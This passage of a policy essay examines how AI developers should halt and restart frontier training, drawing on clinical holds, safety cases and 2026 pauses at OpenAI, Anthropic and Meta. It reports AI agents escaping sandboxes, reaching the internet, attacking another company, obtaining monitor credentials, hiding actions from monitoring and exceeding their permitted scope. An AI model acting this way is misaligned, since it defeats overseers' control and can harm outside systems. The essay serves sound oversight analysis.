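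California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for handling safety risks at large AI developers. The developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. It must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

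Unlike the offshore rule, which protects people who stop work, the Californian law protects people who report concerns. A researcher who reports a suspicious run through the official channel is covered, but one who shuts it down would have to argue that the law applies. The law also leaves out contractors and employees without safety duties, who may well be the first to notice something odd. An engineer who maintains a shared software service is a likely example.

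Monthly updates would be too slow for a run that could cause harm within hours. A developer could address this itself by promising in writing not to penalize anyone who stops a run in good faith, and by publishing how often staff do so. If nobody stopped a run for a year at a company with thousands of them, that would suggest staff are afraid to use this power or don't know they have it.

### What lifts a hold

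To end a clinical hold, a sponsor must submit a complete response that addresses every issue listed in the FDA's order. The FDA then lifts or maintains the hold and explains why. Waiting does not end the hold. If all of a drug's studies stay on hold for a year, the FDA can declare the research inactive, and the sponsor must then submit a new plan before resuming.

In February 2021 bluebird bio suspended trials of a gene therapy for sickle cell disease because a patient had developed leukaemia, and the FDA imposed a hold. The therapy uses a modified virus to insert a gene into a patient's cells, and a gene inserted in the wrong place can switch on another gene that causes cancer. In this patient's cancer cells, the company found that the inserted gene had landed in a gene with no known role in leukaemia. The FDA lifted the hold in June. A good explanation of one case was enough to resume the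 trials but did not end the concern, and the therapy's approval in 2023 still came with a prominent warning about blood cancer.

The long dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new or stronger abilities, shows what happens without a clear condition for restarting. The controversial experiments make viruses more infectious or more deadly. In January 2012, after two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause to allow time for public discussion. That proved too short, and the pause lasted a year.

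In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread through the air among mammals. The pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories, including the CDC's anthrax incident, and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. It affected 21 projects at first, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10 of them.

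The policy took more than three years. The government commissioned a study of risks and benefits, which ran to about a thousand pages, and an advisory board made recommendations in 2016. The Department of Health and Human Services published its rules in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. Under the new rules, a panel had to review each proposal reasonably anticipated to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The panel asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely.

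These were sensible questions, but the panel could ask them only about proposals that funding agencies referred to it, and it reviewed just a handful in the first several years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the department for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. A strict condition for restarting has little effect if the people who want to do the work can decide that it doesn't apply to them.

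In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, at least until his science office had written another policy. He gave the office 120 days. The NIH told researchers to suspend dozens of studies that summer, but the office missed its September deadline.

Ending either federal pause depended on the government finishing a document. Laboratories could do nothing to shorten the pauses, even with excellent containment, so those with poor containment had no particular reason to improve. Under a clinical hold, by contrast, the party that wants to resume must show that doing so is safe.

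### A safety case as permission to proceed

After Piper Alpha, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. British law has required one since the 1990s. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, so the regulator doesn't have to find a fault to prevent the work.

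*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that AI developers should be able to explain, in a safety case, why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It counts training as development, so a developer could need an accepted safety case before starting a training run and again before resuming one that was halted.

Here is a small invented case for restarting a reinforcement learning run after an escape. Its main claim is that the model is acceptably unlikely to reach an outside computer unnoticed over the next 14 days while it runs on this cluster without live internet access.

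| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't get out of the sandbox | The strongest available model tried and failed | No escapes in 300 attempts | A new tool, a changed network or a more capable checkpoint |
| If it gets out, staff will stop it in time | Monitors detect escapes and the stop order works | All 60 staged escapes detected, and a successful shutdown drill | A model that hides its actions or interferes with the monitor |
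| The earlier escape can't happen again | Engineers found the cause and removed it everywhere | A search for the same fault in every cluster, and a replay of the escape | Another copy of the faulty setting |

With 95 per cent confidence, the 300 failed attempts put the chance of escape below about 1 per cent per attempt. The 60 detected escapes put the chance of missing one below about 5 per cent. If the two barriers fail independently, multiplying these limits gives 0.05 per cent, or one unnoticed escape in 2,000 attempts. A large run could easily contain 2,000 attempts, so the developer would need much more evidence.

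The barriers may not be independent either. In July, OpenAI's agents gained access to credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. If an escaped model can switch off the monitor, the chance of an unnoticed escape could be as high as the chance of any escape, twenty times higher than if the barriers were independent. Writing out the argument doesn't solve this problem, but it gives a reviewer a specific assumption to challenge.

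### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed practices that could form the basis of safety cases for RL training. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

The alignment part is mainly about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. OpenAI suggests that people and AI agents check the training data for tasks that reward such behaviour, and that graders penalise models for exploiting the test environment. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, making it less informative to monitors. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that block further progress.

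To test containment, OpenAI recommends doing a safety analysis and then using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch. Monitoring should catch as many bad actions as possible, even if that means more false alarms. The most serious alerts should page someone and automatically pause the run. OpenAI also wants developers to keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, so that investigators can rely on them.

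The proposal covers only RL training, not internal use or release. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The company argues that each new level of AI ability brings complexity that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

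The practices look good, and several respond to what went wrong in the summer. But they are a list of safeguards, and a safety case also needs an argument that the safeguards are enough. That requires a limit on acceptable risk, which OpenAI has not published for training. It also requires someone who can reject the argument. A British platform operator has to convince a regulator, but OpenAI makes that decision itself.

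*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) proposes rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, drawing on their long use in other safety-critical industries. It defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition is hard to apply to a training run. An aircraft's design stays much the same after approval, but a model in training changes every day, so a safety case written for today's checkpoint may be wrong about next week's. A developer would have to state how much further training the case covers and write a new one when the run reaches that point.

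Safety cases have also failed in the older industries. In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, and an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had missed the danger. The people who wrote the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards it identified "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job.

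Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has argued that safety cases are prone to failure because people who set out to show that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A company that has halted an expensive run has an even stronger motive to look for such evidence. One remedy is to pay a separate team to write the case that the run is still dangerous, and to give both cases to whoever decides whether to restart.

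### When a halted run should resume

The best restart conditions specify the fault to be fixed. After OpenAI made repairs in early July and restarted its hacking tests, its agents were back on the internet in less than two days. A condition modelled on the FDA's complete response would have required the company to explain, before restarting, how the agents had got out, why its staff had missed them, and where else the same thing could happen. Gulfstream did something similar when it recalculated the G650's takeoff speeds before resuming takeoff tests.

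A period without escapes after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. Suppose a model escaped about once in every 1,000 runs before the halt. If the developer changed nothing, it would still have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no escape in the next 500 runs. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to show that the rate had fallen. It can learn more in less time from deliberate attempts to break out.

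Whoever approves the restart should not be responsible for the schedule, and someone outside the company should test the repair beforehand. OpenAI resumed training and using its most capable models on 1 October. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to Singh. Training might have been safe despite them, but it would have been better to know about them before the restart.

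A developer can restart work in stages. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved its paused workloads to more secure systems. But the CDC's gradual restart did not prevent the Ebola mistake, so a developer should watch the first runs after a restart more closely than usual.

A fixed waiting period can still be useful as a minimum. Anthropic's 14-day delay before capability research, for example, doesn't require staff to find anything in particular before it ends. The developer should decide at the start what they need to show by day 14 and extend the delay if they haven't shown it.

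An indefinite halt also causes problems, as the gain-of-function pause showed. If people think a halt could last for years, they will be more reluctant to call one and more eager to find exemptions. A review date helps, as long as missing it doesn't restart the work. The developer could promise to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete response and to publish its reasons. If it missed that deadline, the run would stay stopped and the board would have to explain the delay.

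## The halts of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all stopped or delayed work on powerful models because of safety worries. The table lists the halts they had made public by early December.

| When | What stopped | Trigger | Did a written rule require it? | How long | Condition for resuming | Outside check before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | Skill at hacking | Unclear | About four months | Unclear | None known |
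| Before 20 July | OpenAI: staff access to a long-horizon model | The model got around its restrictions | No known rule | Over by 20 July | New tests and safeguards | None known |
| July and August | OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | The attack on Hugging Face | No known rule | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring | None known |
| July and August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests and higher-risk RL | Breaches during tests | No known rule | Several weeks, longer for some RL | Unclear | None known |
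| From 7 August | OpenAI: Astra work below a new security standard | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes, in substance | Different for each job | Each job must meet the standard | None known |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The attack, and early results from Astra | In part | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | None known |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | Only for the run involved | 11 days | Break-out tests and repairs | None known |
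| September | Meta: launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model strayed outside its permitted scope in tests | Possibly | Open-ended | Unclear | None known |
| Autumn | Anthropic: full internal deployment of a frontier model | Unclear | No known rule | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
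| Autumn | Anthropic: general release of some frontier models | Weak protection against misuse | Unclear | Open-ended | Better detection and prevention of misuse | None known |
| November | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | Precaution | No | At least six weeks, to January | The company is satisfied with its progress | None known |
| From November | Anthropic: capability research with each new frontier model | The end of training | Yes, a trial rule | 14 days | Only the wait itself | None known |

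### Halts after a model misbehaved

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn staff access to a model built for long, unattended tasks. During limited internal use, the model had failed in ways that the company's earlier tests hadn't caught. A persistent model has more chances to do something unwanted, so a short test can easily miss the problem. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests before it gave staff limited access again. A capability threshold would probably not have triggered this halt, because the problem was the model's behavior rather than its skill.

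On the same day, OpenAI's staff traced the attack on Hugging Face to the company's own agents. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Other research and customer products continued, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

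OpenAI's staff spent the two weeks attacking their own research environments to find weaknesses, and extended their monitoring. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored some other runs in which models used tools.

OpenAI worked out what a restart would require only after it had stopped. It wrote the new security requirements over the following weeks, then decided job by job which work met them. That is understandable for a company reacting to an attack it hadn't foreseen, but it meant nobody could say at the start what would end the halt.

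OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run while it did smaller training runs to see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It started the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suggested it didn't need a pause like this because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused work too. It had stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own, after its models' breaches came to light in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

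For several weeks, Anthropic had also stopped using its higher-risk RL environments, the settings in which a model attempts tasks during training. Lower-risk training could continue. By 1 September most RL was running again, but some high-risk environments were still off. Fortune (2026) linked the pause partly to Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

These dates are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August claim. If the pause began in late July and lasted several weeks, it was still in effect or had only just ended when Axios reported the claim.

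### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of test results, not the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. In early August, internal tests showed a large improvement in coding and hacking, and on 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level.

A model is Critical in hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

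- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. These included isolated test environments, limits on networks and tools, stronger protection for the weights and more monitoring. Eleven days later, many jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

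OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of a company halting work under a written rule about capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. OpenAI applied the rule before it knew whether Astra had reached the framework's Critical level.

The company then looked for firmer evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra again did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

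In expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a malicious file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account complete control. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

The investigation took 25 days. If OpenAI had waited for the result before tightening its controls, staff would have spent those days running a Critical model under the old ones.

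When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it also declared the model's safeguards good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set meant to trick it into helping hackers, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 got past the model's own refusals, so the company relies on other software to catch those.

OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that had led to the July attack, and left surrounding systems open as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, and Sol's result shows that the bait could attract a model. But how low Astra's true failure rate is likely to be depends on the number of tests, and Astra might have recognised the bait as a test.

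OpenAI decided to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this would stop some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities.

### How the September pause ended

OpenAI's broadest halt followed the second escape, in September. The company stopped training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which is probably a misprint.

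OpenAI's August procedure for top-priority alerts covered only the run in which the model escaped. OpenAI chose to stop the other runs as well, which was sensible because other clusters might well have had similar errors. It did not pause work on less capable models.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. Some found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The agents exploited errors in OpenAI's own services and previously unknown flaws in free software built into its systems.

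One of these flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. OpenAI's sandbox could therefore have been vulnerable even if OpenAI had configured its own services perfectly.

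OpenAI fixed what the agents had found, improved its monitoring and its system for shutting runs down, and restarted. This was better preparation than the narrow repairs of early July. OpenAI described the result carefully, saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while also hiding their actions from its monitoring. This is weaker than showing that a model can't get out, because there might still be difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

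The condition also depends on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders can't tell from what the companies have published whether the monitoring vulnerability was still open when training resumed.

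### Releases held back

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company held Mythos back for four months, from February to June. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he cited this as evidence of restraint when defending Anthropic against critics in October. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, he estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

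During those months Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, and selected partners did too from April. The delay cost Anthropic sales and protected the public from some misuse, but the company still benefited from using the model in its own research. Tech Trenches also notes that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer therefore can't assume that a new version will behave as well as the last one. The UK AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, so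 shelving the release did not end work on this line of models.

Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was apparently arguing that companies already wait when they need to. One delayed launch is weak evidence for that, especially since Meta's models had hacked real systems before release.

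In the autumn Anthropic also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse (Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). The company still released new versions of Mythos and Fable on 9 November.

Anthropic separately delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This may well have been the more useful of the two delays, because it also limited what the model could do inside the company.

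### Anthropic's delayed training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for new laws and described a step Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. The company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

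Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make their weights harder to steal.

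Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and Amodei said that AI tools were finding similar numbers across the industry. Still, the number suggests that a November start would have left many unfixed flaws in the systems around the new model's weights.

Anthropic is also replacing some outside software with its own, to depend less on code like Brotli. Claude is helping to write the replacements, which speeds up the work, but Anthropic will have to check Claude's code very carefully if it helps contain later models.

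The company says that before it adopts an important new training method, it will assess whether the method is safe and leaves the model easy to monitor. For example, a method that lowered training costs but made the model's reasoning harder to read might fail this check.

Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the delay sets Anthropic back less, but the January run may also use better methods than a November run would have. The resulting model could be more capable than the one Anthropic originally planned, so a six-week delay may slow the growth of AI abilities by less than six weeks.

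Amodei said training would start later than January "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This condition is better than a fixed date because training doesn't begin automatically when the time is up. But it doesn't specify what would satisfy the company. A more exact version might require, for example, that outside testers try for 30 days to copy the weights from the new clusters and fail.

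### An earlier account of the same delay

Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors a month before the essay appeared, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus, which says the company had "recently" decided to delay pre-training a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft, and lists the delay among the risks to its business.

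The two accounts are compatible but differ in emphasis. The October prospectus, as Tech Trenches describes it, gave only security as the reason for the delay and presented the delay as a risk to investors. The November essay added alignment as a reason and presented the delay as evidence of responsible leadership.

The prospectus also helps to date the decision. Anthropic chose the delay before METR's findings of 5 November and before its own admission five days later that it had met its threshold for AI research, though a reader of the essay might assume that these led to the delay. Anthropic's staff may have heard some of the findings earlier, since METR had been working inside the company since August. Even so, no published rule required Anthropic to wait.

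### The 14-day wait

Amodei's essay also introduced Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. Safety and security work may start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait. He suggested 60 to 90 days for a legally required wait.

The rule delays research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work 20 per cent faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they would do about 12 days' worth of work at the new model's speed, so the wait would delay them by a little over two days. If the new model doubled their speed, the wait would delay them by seven days.

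The rule therefore makes Anthropic forgo the most progress when a model speeds up research most, which is also when a delay is most valuable. In ordinary cases, its main benefit is that safety researchers get to study the model first. But the wait ends regardless of what they find, so if Anthropic discovered something worrying on day 13, the rule would still allow it to start capability research on day 15.

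### What set off each halt

Most of the broad halts came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's two-week pause came after its agents had attacked another company, and its September pause after a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's summer halt followed breaches in its tests. As far as OpenAI has described it, the damage from the long-horizon model occurred inside the company, but in that case too, staff acted only after the model had got around its restrictions.

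Measured ability led to fewer halts. Anthropic held back Mythos because it was so good at hacking, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra for the same reason. OpenAI delayed the largest RL run for both kinds of reason, citing the July attack and the early results from Astra. The tests that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra measured how the model behaved rather than what it could do.

Anthropic's delay of pre-training and its 14-day wait were the most clearly precautionary of the year's halts. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts the training delay with OpenAI's September pause, which followed a breach. The contrast is somewhat generous to Anthropic, which took this precaution only after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems and after it had watched OpenAI deal with a worse attack. Still, a company that delays training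 before the model exists has no new weights to lose in the meantime, an advantage that none of the halts after incidents had.

The halts after incidents were short. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Between then and 1 October, its two pauses stopped RL training on at least some of its best models for about 25 of the 73 days. In August Axios observed that both companies were slowing some releases and OpenAI was pausing some work, but neither was stopping. That was still true in December. Every halt left other frontier work running, and several were meant to let the same work continue more safely.

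### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that the company had delayed anything. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when pre-training begins. The prospectus partly answers this objection. Misleading investors in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date. But the prospectus doesn't show that November was a realistic starting date, and a project that was already running late could look the same from outside.

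OpenAI's pauses are no easier to check. The company announced the two-week pause only after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its summer halt when most of its RL training was running again. Outsiders therefore could not ask for evidence during either halt or object to the restart. OpenAI did better with the Astra and September halts, which it announced while they were still in force, but it waited until three weeks after restarting to explain how the September pause had ended.

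The companies also decide for themselves when they are ready to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August because it judged that it had met its new requirements. The second escape happened 23 days later, possibly in a different run. An outside tester might also have missed the configuration error that caused it, but would have had less reason to want the run to start.

Amodei largely accepts the general point, writing in the essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic's answer so far is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, an arrangement OpenAI has also promised. Such an evaluator could easily confirm when a training run started, or which research jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei mentions evaluators as possible judges of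 what counts as capability research, but that he doesn't say anyone will check the wait or publish a record of it.

The evaluators may also see less than the companies promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks the companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, because they have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Amodei doesn't explain how the company would discover this, so the promise depends on people reaching an unwelcome conclusion about their own work.

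OpenAI reported that halting caused great cost and delay to its frontier research. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead.

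Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the essay came out. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because the company was joining a widely used stock index that day, so index funds had to buy its shares. But Anthropic had also kept releasing products, with Opus 5.5 in September and the new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. A model that starts training in January instead of November will reach customers later, so most of the revenue lost to the delay would be lost in 2027.

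## Why a developer may not stop, and what could make it do so

Each company that halted development in 2026 decided to do so on its own, and its rivals could keep training while it waited. This gives every developer a reason to stop late, briefly or not at all. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards, largely because of what competitors might do.

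### Two developers and a dangerous model

Suppose developers A and B are equally advanced, and each has reason to think its next model is dangerous. Each can pause for six months or continue. If only one continues, it gains a lead worth $4 billion and the other loses $4 billion. Each developer that continues also creates a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost each company $30 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, an average loss of $3 billion each. These figures are invented. The table shows each company's average result in billions of dollars.

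| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: +1 |
| A continues | A: +1, B: −7 | A: −6, B: −6 |

Each company is $1 billion better off if it continues, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and lose $6 billion each, although they would have lost nothing if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause wouldn't solve it, because each company would still gain $1 billion by breaking the promise, but a fine of more than $1 billion for continuing would.

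Now suppose a lead is worth only $2 billion to the company that gains it, while falling behind still costs $4 billion. A company that continues alone now loses $1 billion on average, so neither wants to continue if it knows the other has paused. But pausing alone still costs $7 billion, compared with $6 billion if both continue, so each company needs to be sure that its rival will pause too. Reliable inspections would be enough here, without a fine.

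The table covers only the two companies. If an accident would also cost the public $300 billion, the case for pausing becomes much stronger, but neither company's figures change.

Competition may also encourage caution. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. But admitting evaluators costs a company much less than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a long pause. Amodei himself doesn't want to rely on goodwill. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that the public is in danger if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments.

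### Why a clinical hold costs a drug company less

A drug company also loses time to its rivals when the FDA puts its trial on hold, but the FDA can stop the rivals' trials too if they share the danger. In January 2003 a second child in a French gene therapy trial developed a leukaemia-like illness. The FDA then halted 27 American trials that used the same general type of virus to carry genes into blood stem cells, so no company had to wonder whether the others would stop.

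An AI developer that stops has much less protection from rivals than a drug company whose drug is put on hold. If only that company's drug is dangerous, the company falls behind, but its rivals still can't sell their drugs in the United States without completing their own trials, and patents usually prevent them from copying the drug on hold. A rival AI developer with an equally dangerous model can keep training it and may release it within weeks.

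### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for developers to stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models. The developer also stops releasing them, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
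3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, guards its weights, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the developers have met agreed safety thresholds.

Nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so the scheme would require developers to keep the weights of frontier models private. Its ban on publishing research is meant to keep others from quickly building the same dangerous capability.

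Alaga and Schuett wanted pauses to be rare because they are so disruptive, but did not propose a threshold for failing. They also left open which models count as similar. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, Anthropic could have argued that its own models were different because it had trained them differently, or accepted that they were similar because they were also good at hacking. Companies would need to agree beforehand on what counts as similar, since a rival can always find some difference.

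The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes companies pause.

| Version | What makes a company pause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public has to know about the danger |
| Agreement | A promise among developers | Competition law |
| Shared auditor | A contract with one auditor, under which all pause if any model fails | Every important developer has to sign |
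| Law | A legal duty to test and pause | Governments have to pass it, and it stops at the border |

Competition (antitrust) law is a serious obstacle to the second version. It generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because customers suffer when companies do this to protect profits. In 1969 the US government accused car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. A safety motive may not be a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting their argument that price competition would endanger the public.

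Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could pass on the test results, which would avoid some antitrust concerns because competitors wouldn't need to talk to each other. This would help, but a court might still treat matching contracts with one auditor as an agreement among the companies. A law requiring the pause would be safer for them because they would be obeying the government. Congress could also exempt safety pauses from antitrust law.

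Developers have since come closest to the voluntary version. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses overlapped in the summer of 2026, but each company was responding to its own incidents. In September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on self-regulation and is not legally enforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist*.

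Parts of the shared-auditor version also exist. METR has examined Anthropic's research from inside the company, and METR and Redwood Research have reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an agreement to stop if METR finds a danger at the other.

### A common limit based on prediction

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that all developers could share a limit based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

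A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate log-perplexity, a tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

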